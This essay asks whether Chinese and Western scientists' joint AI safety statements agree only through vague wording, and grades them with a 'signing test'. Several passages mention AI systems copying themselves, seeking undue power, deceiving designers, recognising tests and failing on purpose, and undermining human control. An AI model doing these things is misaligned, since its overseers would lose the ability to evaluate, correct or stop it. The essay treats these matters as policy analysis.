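# Do Chinese and Western scientists agree on AI risk only by being vague?

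## What the critics claim and how to test it

Since 2023, scientists from China and from Western countries have repeatedly signed the same texts about the dangers of advanced AI. Some of these texts run to a few lines, others to a hundred pages. The term *joint document* covers all of them: any statement, report or research agenda that carries the names of scientists from both China and Western countries. Critics say that the signers agree only because the wording is too broad for anyone to object to. The main joint documents are these:

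- 2023: an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology, with a call for a six-month pause on models larger than GPT-4. Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, signed it, according to Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*
- 2023: a statement on the risk of human extinction from AI, from the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco. Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment (2025) count leading Chinese figures among those who took part.
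- 2023: the first statement of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between senior scientists, from a meeting near Oxford.
- March 2024: the second IDAIS statement, from Beijing, with a list of red lines (capabilities or behaviours that no AI system should be allowed to have or show).
- May 2024: the interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, with contributors from 30 countries, China among them.
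- 2024: the third IDAIS statement, from Venice.
- May 2025: the Singapore Consensus, a research agenda that came out of a meeting of over 100 people on 26 April, as Singapore AISI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) records.
- July 2025: the fourth IDAIS statement, from Shanghai.
- July 2026: a new edition of the research agenda, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), by Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They include people from Tsinghua University, Alibaba and Huawei as well as from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

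Few other texts carry names from both sides. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 44 American and Chinese policy and company documents in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*. They left out international declarations to see what each side writes for its own public, and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. But that overlap is a judgement by outside readers, and American officials have not signed the Chinese regulations. Both governments have backed a few of the same texts, such as the Bletchley Declaration of 2023 and a UN resolution of 2024, but China did not join the intergovernmental statement at the Seoul summit in 2024. Official talks in Geneva the same year achieved little. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese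 brought foreign-policy experts who wanted to lift export controls.

### The charge of vagueness

Critics mostly make the charge in passing, and the sharpest versions concern governments rather than scientists. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, calls the leaked draft of the 2025 summit statement "a vague, fluffy document bereft of firm commitments and concrete actions". Karman Lucero, writing for Project Syndicate about the Geneva talks, predicted that both countries would "continue to pay lip service to dialogue".

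Criticism of the scientists themselves is milder. The Logogram essay calls the views of several prominent Chinese researchers "somewhat fuzzy" and asks of their public statements, "Is it just performative?" It mostly rejects that idea. Some experts may speak up to look like visionaries, but most of the statements in the essay were in Chinese and for Chinese audiences, so they make little sense as a show for foreigners. In *bpomo's shortform*, an online forum thread, Ben Pomeranz, who describes himself as new to AI safety, proposes a conference where researchers would have to word the outcomes they want so that others can verify them. A heading like "scalable oversight" (ways for people to supervise systems that outperform them) would not be enough. One reply dismisses the Singapore priorities as "quite broad", though its writer admits to knowing very little about them.

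Together, these remarks support a stronger argument than any one critic makes. The organisers of the 2025 Singapore meeting were looking for research areas that are "broadly agreed to be valuable", in the words of Singapore Conference on AI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. A topic that one camp rejects will not get onto such a list, so the list will be unanimous however much the participants disagree. Casper and colleagues write that agreement on research priorities serves every party "at little to no competitive cost". They offer this as a reason to cooperate, but people will sign almost anything that requires no sacrifice, so a signature reveals little about the signer. Publicity can then make the agreement seem broader than it is. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* calls the Venice statement "the first-ever consensus among leading scientists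 from both East and West". A minister who reads that may well believe that the experts have settled something they never discussed.

Two replies to the critics deserve weight. First, participants who agree on specifics might still publish only generalities, because detailed talks about advanced AI could spread dangerous know-how or expose what a country's systems can do. Guest and Williams (2024) give this warning in *Topics for track IIs*. (A Track II dialogue is a meeting between people who do not speak for their governments, often to prepare the ground for official talks.) Second, agreeing on what to measure can be useful even while people dispute the result. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), a paper on the role of a leading machine-learning conference, makes this reply using the example of openly released AI models. Experts largely agree that the right measure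 is marginal risk, the danger that a release adds to what already exists, but disagree about how large that risk is.

### What turns on the three contested questions

The critics' complaint is about three questions. One is how likely loss of control is, meaning that AI systems come to operate outside human control with no clear path to regaining it. The higher this probability, the more a person should be willing to give up for safety. Let *p* be the probability of loss of control, *L* the size of the loss, *r* the share of the risk that some measure removes, and *C* the cost of that measure. On a simple reckoning, the measure is worthwhile when *p* × *r* × *L* > *C*. If it removes a tenth of the risk, someone who puts *p* at 1% should accept a cost of up to 0.1% of *L*, and someone who puts it at 50% should accept up to 5%. The same inequality makes precise the critics' point about signatures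 that commit the signer to little. A sincere signature shows only that the signer's *p* exceeds *C* / (*r* × *L*), which tells us almost nothing about *p* when *C* is close to zero.

Whether and when to pause or slow AI development is a separate dispute. A country or company that stops alone may lose its lead, and a joint halt requires some way to check that the other side has stopped too, so people can want a slowdown and still oppose any particular proposal for one. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) reports that at the 2026 World Economic Forum the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured a slower pace but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would constrain China's AI development and place "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities". Brookings' *How the US and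 China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* quotes him and objects. Huang Tiejun signed the 2023 pause letter, but said in a 2025 interview that the right response to risk was to build stronger shields rather than blunt the spear. He gave no sign of having changed his mind about the letter.

The last dispute is over which evaluations should bind developers. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, and it is *binding* when its result decides, by rule, whether a developer may train the model further or release it. A company under such a rule could spend a fortune on a model and then have to shelve it, and whoever writes the test gains a great deal of power. Agreement on testing does not settle this dispute. Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own evaluations for extreme risks, and the Carnegie Endowment article cites the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark as saying that the results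 resembled his company's. That is real convergence in measurement, but it leaves open what anyone should have to do after a bad result. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, a more hopeful reading from a Geneva security-policy centre, leaves the same question open. The common ground it describes is that certain dangers should be "tested for, by someone, before a model ships".

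A text can settle one of these questions and leave the other two open, because a person's answer to one doesn't determine their answers to the others. Someone who thinks loss of control is quite likely might still oppose binding tests because models can cheat on them. Casper and colleagues' priorities include evaluations that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested and may understate its abilities.

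### Four things that "vague" can mean

The simplest way for a text to avoid disagreement is to leave a question out, sometimes because one party insisted. According to RUSI, the *Times* reported that the United States had stipulated that the Paris statement not mention existential risk.

A general statement, by contrast, does mention the subject, but too broadly to reveal the dispute. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* contains the text of the first IDAIS statement, which begins by calling for coordinated global action to prevent uncontrolled development "from posing unacceptable risks to humanity". People with very different ideas of what is unacceptable can all endorse that wording.

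In other cases the wording is definite, but the two sides read it differently. "Safety" is the obvious candidate. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) notes that China defines AI risks more explicitly in terms of sovereignty, social stability and national security, while Canada, the US, the UK and the EU share an approach rooted in rights and democratic values. A word's meaning can shift even within a single paper. The Logogram essay describes a 2021 Chinese paper, co-authored by Huang, that uses "consciousness" in one place to mean something like the ability to learn efficiently and in another to mean the quality that lets a machine escape human control. This kind of vagueness is the hardest to detect, because the signers may not know about it.

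Finally, a text may openly record where experts disagree. People sometimes call such texts vague because they lack a clear conclusion. Chatham House praises the interim International Scientific Report for highlighting uncertainties and for not pushing a single definition of AI safety. Critics who want candour should welcome that, even if the report leaves questions unsettled.

### The signing test and the five grades

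The *signing test* checks whether a sentence settles a contested question. If two people with opposite answers to the question could both sign the sentence without changing their minds, it does not settle the question.

People who disagree about AI risk can sign the same call to "develop better tests for dangerous capabilities" without changing their views. Someone who puts the probability of loss of control at 1% can sign it, perhaps because better tests would help against ordinary cybercrime or would show the alarm to be overblown. Someone who puts it at 50% can sign in the hope of an early warning. A supporter and an opponent of binding tests can also both sign, because the call includes nothing about what should follow from a result. Only the supporter could sign a hypothetical rule that no company may release a model scoring above 60 on a named test, so agreement on that rule would show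 some agreement about binding tests. It would not show agreement about the probability of loss of control, since the person at 1% might accept the rule as a precaution with little downside.

Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, and 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The experts fell into two clusters, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. Unless one cluster contains at least 78% of the experts, those who agreed must include people from both.

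Real joint documents contain similar sentences. The 2026 Singapore priorities include research on "practical thresholds for unacceptable levels of risk" in biology and chemistry, and on clear red lines for AI that undermines human control. Someone who wants thresholds to stop a release and someone who wants them only to inform the developer could both fund this work. The contributors go a little further when they write that better methods will not be enough without "stronger incentives and accountability mechanisms". Someone who opposes all outside accountability would object to that, but an opponent of binding tests could take "accountability" to mean a published report.

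A five-grade scale helps because a pass-or-fail test would group all these sentences together. Each grade describes what a reader finds in a text on one contested question, so a text may get different grades on different questions. The example sentences in the table are invented, and all concern binding evaluations.

| Grade | Example | Who could sign it |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | (nothing on the subject) | Anyone |
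| General heading only | "Better evaluations are a priority." | Both supporters and opponents of binding tests |
| Records the disagreement | "Some experts want test results to decide release; others want them only to inform it." | Both, and the reader learns that they differ |
| Takes a position without a measurable trigger | "Developers must not release a model that tests show to be too dangerous." | Supporters only, but they may disagree about what is too dangerous |
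| Takes a position with a measurable trigger | "Developers must not release a model that scores above 60 on test T." | Only supporters who accept that line |

The last row contains what specialists call a risk threshold, a measurable level of risk or capability at which a stated action must follow.

The test is limited because it examines only the sentences people sign. Two people who sign an empty sentence may agree about everything, but only what they say separately can show that. People also sign texts they half accept, as Huang's case suggests, so even a sentence that settles a question may not reflect what every signer thinks.

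### Masked disagreement or a working agreement

If a joint document gets low grades throughout, two bodies of theory offer opposite explanations. The suspicious explanation comes from the historian and philosopher of science John Beatty. His *Masking Disagreement among Experts* (2006) examines a panel of geneticists that the US National Academy of Sciences commissioned to advise on the maximum acceptable dose of radiation. The panel's 1956 report presented a consensus on such matters as the amount of mutation that a given dose would cause. The panel kept from the public how far its members disagreed about the uncertainty in those figures and about how to calculate them.

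Beatty suggests that a committee might do this because its members think it good for the public to hear one voice, much as parents put aside their differences in front of children. They may also be protecting their standing, because experts who openly contest each other's knowledge may make people doubt that any of them is competent. Experts with a good record on public questions can appeal to that record, so those without one have more reason to play down their quarrels. Overcoming Bias' *Masking Expert Disagreement*, a blog post on the paper, raises the harsher question of whether outsiders may infer that experts who hide their disagreements know less than they pretend.

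Scientists who warn about loss of control are in the weak position that Beatty describes. Loss of control has not happened, so nobody has a record of predicting it. If his account fits, the joint texts should show less disagreement than what the same people say on their own, and their differences should appear as soon as someone proposes a rule with a number in it.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein gives the kinder account in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995). He observed that people in legal disputes often agree on a result, and on a narrow explanation for it, without agreeing on any fundamental principle. When they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular. He regards this as a source of social stability and a way for people who differ to show each other respect. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) applied the idea to AI policy. It addressed a different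 divide, between scholars who worry about present harms and scholars who worry about distant ones, and proposed that the two groups work together on selected policies while keeping their separate outlooks.

Defenders of joint documents can easily read too much support into Sunstein's work. His 1995 article praises agreement on particulars, whereas a text that consists of headings records agreement only on general topics. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, also recognises agreements on abstract formulations, such as freedom of speech, which he considers crucial to making constitutions. But life under an existing constitution depends on agreement about particular doctrines and practices, and somebody would still have to reach that kind of agreement for AI.

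On Sunstein's account, then, a healthy joint document should leave out the probability of loss of control but specify what to do, such as which incidents a company must report and how fast. Later documents should also be more specific. Some people close to the dialogues already recommend this approach. According to an analysis on China-US Focus, a website about relations between the two countries, the most productive unofficial talks on military AI are likely to concentrate on "practice rather than principles". A Tsinghua University expert whose views appear in the newsletter AI Safety in China calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and prefers narrow issues, such as technical exchanges on safety evaluation and a dialogue on terminology.

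Neither account predicts that the signers' own answers will converge. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* does, claiming that beliefs about AI risk should converge as the dangers become more apparent and that dialogue between experts would probably speed this up. It also proposes surveying American and Chinese experts on what the risks are and which methods would best address them.

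## The International Dialogues on AI Safety and their red lines, 2023 to 2025

Five of the joint documents come from the IDAIS meetings. Many of the same people signed several of them, so changes in wording from one to the next usually reflect more than changes in who signed. The second statement lists five red lines.

### Who meets and who signs

Four computer scientists convened the first dialogue in October 2023: Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Stuart Russell of UC Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, and Zhang is a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu. A small organisation, the Safe AI Forum, now runs the series. It started inside FAR.AI, a safety research non-profit, and became independent in the second half of 2024, according to *Advancing global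 action to minimize extreme AI risks*. The Forum takes no money from corporate AI labs, according to the organisers' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. But some of its partners train models, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which helped host the 2025 meeting.

The scientists write their statements before they meet officials. In Beijing they finished the statement on the first day and presented it to senior Chinese officials and company heads on the second (*Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, 2024). In Venice they worked on the text for the first half of the meeting, and policy experts, including former heads of state, joined for the rest (*Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, 2024). This order was probably deliberate, because Fynn Heide, who co-founded the Forum, had studied earlier unofficial diplomacy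 for a guide to running such events, *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023). It also means that governments did not soften the wording at the meetings, the way the United States reportedly did with the Paris summit statement. But the meetings last only two or three days, which is little time to agree on definitions.

Nineteen people signed at Oxford, four of them from Chinese institutions. About half of the Beijing signers worked at Chinese institutions, including Zhang Peng, chief executive of the model developer Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance. Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed in Venice. Sceptics mostly stayed away or received no invitation. DailyAI's *Western, Chinese scientists draw AI development 'red lines'* notes that nobody at the Beijing meeting represented the camp of Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, who has called the idea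 of an existential threat from AI "preposterously ridiculous". The statements can therefore show that Chinese and Western scientists who already took the danger seriously agree, but not how common that worry is on either side.

### What the signatories asked for

The Oxford signatories wanted governments to require registration whenever someone creates, sells or uses a model above a certain capability threshold, including open-source copies. They also wanted governments to monitor large data centres, track AI incidents and make developers submit to independent audits. Developers would have to give the authorities predictions of how their systems would behave, so that a regulator could compare these with what the systems actually did.

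This text already set a penalty for crossing red lines but did not specify the lines. A system that crossed one would be shut down immediately, along with all its copies, and developers of the most advanced models would have to satisfy regulators, during training and before release, that their models would not cross any. However, nobody can shut down every copy of an *open-weight model*, since anyone can download its parameters, modify them and run it. Taken literally, the shutdown clause requires limits on open release, though the signatories did not draw that conclusion.

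They published the statement in English and Chinese, and the two versions differ on one of the contested questions. The English says AI "may" pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades, while the Chinese text, which CHAI published alongside it, says *jiang*, "will". Even "will pose a risk" is not a forecast of disaster, and the difference may be only a translator's choice. Still, the Chinese wording is the stronger of the two, the opposite of what we would expect if Chinese scientists had insisted on weaker wording. The Chinese is also a little firmer on regulation. It requires developers to prove their case in order to obtain the regulator's approval, while the English requires them to do so "to regulators' satisfaction".

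The conveners signed the same statement but emphasized different things in their comments at the time. Russell said that if developers cannot show that their systems are safe, "they cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop." Zhang stressed heavy investment in safety research, and Yao spoke of working together as a global community. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, also signed, although the Oxford statement did not call for a pause like the one in his institute's letter that spring.

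In Beijing the signatories supplied the missing content in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They listed five things that AI systems should not do or be able to do. They also proposed that countries lose access to global markets if an international audit found that their domestic rules fell short of a global standard. Registration would now depend on either a model's capability or its *compute*, the amount of calculation used to train it. Developers would carry the burden of proof. Both statements also demand that developers spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, the only figure in either text.

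A company head who signs a demand like that seems to be offering something expensive. The inequality from the previous section helps to show why the signature is still weak evidence. There, a measure was worthwhile when *p* × *r* × *L* exceeded its cost *C*. Now let *q* be the chance that a signature helps to bring the measure about, and *b* the benefit to the signer's reputation from signing. The signer gains overall when

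*b* + *q* × (*p* × *r* × *L* − *C*) > 0.

If *q* is close to zero, the bracket hardly matters, and even someone who considers the measure far too burdensome gains by signing as long as *b* is positive. A burdensome demand in a text with no legal force is therefore weaker evidence of the signer's beliefs than the size of the demand suggests. This is not evidence that Zhang Peng or Li Hang signed insincerely.

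The third dialogue, in Venice in September 2024, was about enforcement. Its outcome, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), has three parts:

- Emergency preparedness: each state's AI safety authority would agree with the others on model registration, incident reporting, contingency plans and *tripwires* (warning signs fixed in advance that set off a response). An international body would check that states adopted a minimum set of these measures.
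- Safety assurance: developers would submit a *safety case* before they deployed any model above a given capability threshold. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use, and engineers in other safety-critical fields already write them. Independent auditors would review it, and monitoring would continue after release.
- Verification: governments and philanthropists would pay for research into ways to check a developer's claims, and eventually another state's claims, without exposing secrets. The signatories mention audits, software records and mechanisms built into AI chips.

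The signatories proposed that states agree on preparations for advanced AI "regardless of their development timescale". This is close to what Sunstein recommends, since people who expect such systems within three years and people who expect them in thirty can agree on what to prepare. A more important hedge is the change from "should" to "could". The signatories write that states "should mandate" regular testing and independent audits before release, but only that states "could require" independent experts to approve the safety case before further training or deployment, which is the step that would hold up a model.

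The Venice statement, the third in the series, circulates in two versions. In the one Noema printed, the proposed research funds should eventually reach a third of AI research and development spending, the one number that appears in both earlier statements. In the version archived by AGORA, a database of AI governance documents, they should grow to "a significant fraction".

The fourth dialogue met in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025 and concentrated on deception, meaning AI systems that mislead the people who build or test them. The organisers list three requests: that governments require safety evaluations and monitoring from developers, that the international community set "global verifiable red lines" under a coordinating body, and that researchers develop systems that are safe by design. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) notes that earlier statements treated the risks as mostly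 in the future, whereas the Shanghai signatories wrote that some systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' control efforts. Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that works on AI safety, sees a growing consensus on extreme risks, but its chief executive signed the statement, so it is not a neutral judge. The claim about existing systems is specific enough that a researcher who believes the reported cases of deception are artefacts of contrived tests could not sincerely sign it.

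### A fifth statement, from London

The series continued in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, where scientists wrote and signed a statement, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). All four conveners signed. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) includes the full text in English and in an official Chinese translation.

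This statement concerns attacks by criminals, terrorists and other non-state groups using AI, first on computer systems and later with biological agents. It is more specific than its predecessors. The signatories make a testable prediction that groups with minimal capacity will gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They want governments and developers to set thresholds for cyber capabilities that would trigger testing before release and a delay in release, and they want these thresholds in "a legal compact", not only in voluntary promises. They also draw a conclusion that was missing in 2023, that delays matter especially for open-weight models because their release cannot be undone.

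Loss of control, the main subject in Shanghai nine months earlier, appears only once, near the end, as a later danger that the troubles in cybersecurity should warn us about. This is partly because the organisers devoted the meeting to AI-enabled attacks. But it also fits a less flattering pattern, in which the signatories become precise when the danger comes from third parties whom both governments already fear. Even here the wording is not fully precise, since the English text ends with "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" at stake, while the Chinese translation has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives.

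### The five red lines and the signing test

On their own, all five Beijing red lines fail the signing test on binding evaluations. An opponent of binding tests can agree that no AI system should do anything on the list, just as someone can condemn reckless driving and still oppose speed cameras. The lines also leave open how likely loss of control is, because someone who thinks it very unlikely gives up nothing by forbidding it. The lines differ a good deal in what they leave for later argument.

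*Replication or improvement.* The signatories say that no system should be able to copy or improve itself, or build new systems of similar or greater ability, unless people both explicitly approve and assist. The word "able" makes this a limit on what a system can do, so a system could cross the line without ever doing any of these things.

The red line on power seeking is that no system should act to "unduly" increase its power and influence. It commits signers to the least of the five because it depends on how they interpret "unduly." A trading program that buys more shares is increasing its influence, for example, but it violates the red line only if the increase is undue.

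Under the weapons red line, no system should "substantially" increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. The reference to the treaties makes the line somewhat more definite, although treaties bind states rather than AI systems. "Substantially" is unclear without a baseline, which could be a search engine, a textbook or a trained colleague.

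Under the red line on cyberattacks, no system should be able to autonomously carry out attacks that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm". Financial losses can at least be measured, but the signatories named no sum, and they did not say how much human direction an attack may involve before it stops being autonomous.

The red line on deception is that no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other four lines. The tests for those four depend on this one. It is also the hardest to check, because a system that had crossed it would by definition produce reassuring results. A DailyAI writer asks whether we could tell if a model hid its intentions this way.

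The London statement allows a rough check on whether the wording of the red lines has any practical effect. By 2026 the four conveners were writing that, in controlled studies, AI systems gave "substantial" help with virology protocols compared with internet access alone, and that some systems could execute offensive cyber operations that used to take specialists weeks. Both findings come close to lines that the same four people had drawn in Beijing two years earlier. They do not say that either line has been crossed, and the words "red line" do not appear in the London statement. They could defend this, since a laboratory protocol is not a weapon design and a human attacker who uses a model is not an autonomous system. The ease of that defense is the problem, because lines worded this way let a signatory watch capabilities approach the limit without ever having to say that they have reached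 it.

The paragraphs that follow the list in the Beijing statement are less vague. The signatories put the burden on developers to "convincingly demonstrate" that their systems will not cross the red lines, and they want rules that prevent anyone from developing or deploying a system that does. Someone who thinks that test results should only inform a developer could not sincerely sign that. But the statement leaves open which evaluation should bind developers, since the signatories accept experiments, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs without saying how much of any of them is enough.

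### One line worked through: self-replication

The line on replication looks the easiest of the five to test, because testers can check whether a copy exists. In December 2024, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that existing models had already crossed this line because they could make working copies of themselves without human help.

The Beijing signatories left open several questions that affect how to interpret that finding. They did not say whether a copy means a duplicate of the model's files, a second running program, or a program that keeps running after someone tries to stop it. They also did not say where the copying must happen. A model that copies itself inside a test environment, with its own files within reach, has shown less than one that must first get those files from a company's protected systems. Finally, the red line requires both explicit human approval and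 assistance. A researcher's instruction to copy looks like approval but may not count as assistance. On a strict reading, a model that follows the instruction and does the whole task alone has crossed the line, but on a looser reading it has not, because the researcher's request is all the human involvement the signatories had in mind.

Other scientists can accept the Fudan result as an observation and still reject the conclusion that a red line has been crossed. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), the published edition of the research agenda by Casper and colleagues, treats results of this kind as early evidence about component capabilities, the separate skills that a system would need to spread beyond human control. The British government's AI Security Institute makes a similar distinction in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which groups some of its autonomy tasks as "precursors",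 skills that come before a hazardous capability. On this view, a system's ability to copy itself is one item on a longer list that might also include obtaining money and computing power and avoiding detection.

Pan Xudong, a member of the Fudan team, also contributed to the 2026 Singapore agenda, and IDAIS lists him among the signatories in Shanghai. Seven months after his team reported that models had crossed a red line, he signed a call for red lines that can be verified. The two are consistent, and a researcher whose claim had run into this argument might especially want an agreed test.

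The burden of proof makes agreement harder still. One successful copy is enough to show that a model can copy itself, but failures prove much less. A model with a true success rate of *s* has a probability of (1 − *s*)^*n* of failing all of *n* independent trials. By the usual convention, a developer who sees *n* failures and no successes can rule out any value of *s* for which this probability is below 5%, which means values above roughly 3/*n*. Ruling out a success rate above 1% therefore takes about 300 trials without a success, and ruling out one above 0.1% takes about 3,000. A model that makes thousands of attempts a day could still succeed at such rates, so someone has to decide what rate is acceptable. The calculation also assumes that the model is trying to succeed. If it can recognise a test and fail on purpose, its failures show much less, which is why the red line on deception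 matters to all the others.

The other half of the line, on self-improvement, affects ordinary business. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) says that companies may have strong reasons to let AI agents take over their research and engineering, and describes significant automation of this work as a real possibility. A manager who approves such a project has given explicit approval. The Beijing statement does not specify how much human assistance the work would then need to stay within the line, and companies in both countries have a strong incentive to decide that a little is enough.

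The line has still been useful, because it gave the Fudan team a public standard to measure against and gave everyone else something definite to dispute. It also prompted engineering work by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, which in 2025 published a risk framework with red lines and early warning indicators for self-replication and other dangers, and tested 18 leading models against them. The term has spread to the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal to governments, although some Chinese researchers would rather replace red lines with levels of response.

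The line cannot compel action without an agreed test and a judge. No developer had to withdraw a model after the Fudan report, because no institution had the authority to decide whether the finding counted. Scientists could fill part of that gap. Dong Ting of Tsinghua University argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that researchers from China, the US and elsewhere can determine which capabilities need testing and what evidence developers should have to produce before deployment. She adds that it would be naive to expect verification to remove politics altogether from questions such as where red lines are placed and where test data comes from. A test written in one country and applied to another's companies will always invite suspicion, however good the statistics are.

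### Mechanisms without an agreed danger

The press complaint closest to the charge of vagueness is about the Venice statement. The news site Futurism described the signatories as "big on what needs to be done" but "relatively vague" about what the risks are and how they might come about. The usual accusation is the reverse, that scientists name dangers but avoid commitments.

Defenders of the statement can fairly answer half of this criticism. The Venice signatories did not list the dangers because they relied on the Beijing red lines, which they cite. They also proposed that developers submit a safety case, that independent auditors check it and that an international body oversee the arrangement, and that proposal is much more detailed than a heading. The Shanghai signatories proposed mechanisms too, and they described the danger more explicitly, giving examples of systems that undermined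 human control.

The complaint of vagueness still applies to the terms on which this detailed procedure depends. A safety case has to show that a particular bad outcome is unlikely, and an auditor has no definite standard for checking it without knowing what counts as replication or as an undue increase in power. The Venice signatories seem to have known this. They wrote that putting the scheme into practice would require "further scientific consensus on risks and red lines". They also proposed early-warning thresholds, meaning levels of capability at which a model might be getting close to a red line, but did not set any.

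### Grades

| Statement | How likely loss of control is | Whether to pause or slow development | Which evaluations should bind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, 2023 | General heading only | Silent on a general pause; on single systems, a position without a measurable trigger | Position without a measurable trigger |
| Beijing, 2024 | General heading only | As for Oxford | Position without a measurable trigger |
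| Venice, 2024 | General heading only | As for Oxford | Position without a measurable trigger |
| Shanghai, 2025 | General heading only | Silent, in the organisers' summary | Position without a measurable trigger |
| London, 2026 | General heading only | Silent on a general pause; on risky releases, a position without a measurable trigger | Position without a measurable trigger |

The first column is less harsh than it may look. Phrases such as "serious risk" exclude LeCun's view, but they don't separate a signatory who puts the probability of losing control at 1% from one who puts it at 50%. The Shanghai sentence about present systems doesn't separate them either, because a model can try to evade control and fail.

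In the middle column, the signatories repeatedly support stopping a particular system that crosses a line, and someone who opposes all compulsory halts could not agree to that. Their support does not extend to a general slowdown. Huang Tiejun, who also signed the 2023 pause letter, could therefore have signed the Beijing statement either before or after he came to prefer stronger defenses.

The London statement comes closest to the top grade in the last column because its signatories want legally binding thresholds that would delay a release. But they left the choice of numbers to governments and developers.

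## The International AI Safety Report and its practice of recording disagreement

The people who signed the IDAIS statements already took the danger seriously, so their statements could not show how much experts in general disagree. The International AI Safety Report comes closer, because its writers summarise the research and record where experts disagree. It covers *general-purpose AI*, systems that can perform many different kinds of task. Two full editions have followed the interim version of May 2024: Bengio (2025), *International AI Safety Report*, with 96 contributing experts, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), *International AI Safety Report 2026*, with more than 100. Yoshua Bengio, one of the IDAIS conveners, chairs both. Both name Chinese and Western scientists, so they count as joint documents, but nobody signs them as people signed the red lines.

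### How the report is made

The governments at the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023 agreed to support a shared scientific account of the risks of advanced AI. The British government supplies staff and owns the copyright, but according to Bengio it agreed that the scientists would write with complete independence. More than 30 people drafted the 2026 edition. Outside specialists read the early versions, and then senior advisers, companies, civil society groups and an Expert Advisory Panel commented on a consolidated draft. The writers took up comments "where appropriate", and Bengio was ultimately responsible for the report.

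Governments take part through the panel. For the 2025 edition, 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD each nominated a member. China chose Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and the United States chose Saif Khan of its Department of Commerce. Nominees can comment but have no veto. The 2026 rules state that the panel gave "technical feedback only" and that neither the panel nor the report endorses any particular policy. Both editions carry a disclaimer that separates the text from the views of individual contributors and of the governments that supported it.

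Suppose that one government nominee considers loss of control a fantasy and one of the writers considers it likely. At an IDAIS meeting, they would have to find a sentence both could sign, or one of them would have to leave. The International AI Safety Report does not require either of them to sign anything, so the writer can state that experts disagree and give the reasons on each side, and the nominee has little ground for complaint. But the procedure gives them no way to resolve the dispute, since there is no vote and no agreed method for weighing one expert's judgement against another's. Bengio could overrule one side, but governments would probably stop nominating people to a panel whose chair presented his own opinion as the finding.

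When Bengio, the report's chair, wanted to speak for himself, he did so separately from the main text. OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, after the writing of the 2025 edition ended on 5 December 2024 but before it was published. Bengio added a chair's note saying that o3 had achieved a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts, including him, had until recently thought out of reach.

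Chinese scientists also contribute outside the panel. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, the Tsinghua conveners of IDAIS, were senior advisers to both editions, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was in the writing group for both. Zhipu AI reviewed the 2025 draft, but the 2026 list of industry reviewers includes no Chinese company.

### Loss of control in the two editions

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) called the likelihood of extreme control failures "highly contentious". It reported that some researchers saw little progress towards the kinds of system that others feared, while some leading researchers had emphasised scenarios in which society loses control. The 2025 edition found that opinion "varies greatly" on how likely people are to lose control of AI within the next several years. One group of experts finds it implausible, another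 thinks it likely, and others see a modest likelihood that deserves attention because the harm could be so severe. The organisers of the Singapore Conference on AI quoted this passage in their 2025 research agenda as a reason to study the risk further.

In the 2026 edition, opinion on loss of control still "varies greatly", but the report now describes only two groups of experts, those who find it implausible and those who find it "sufficiently likely" to merit attention. The group who thought it likely to occur has either disappeared or been merged with the more moderate group.

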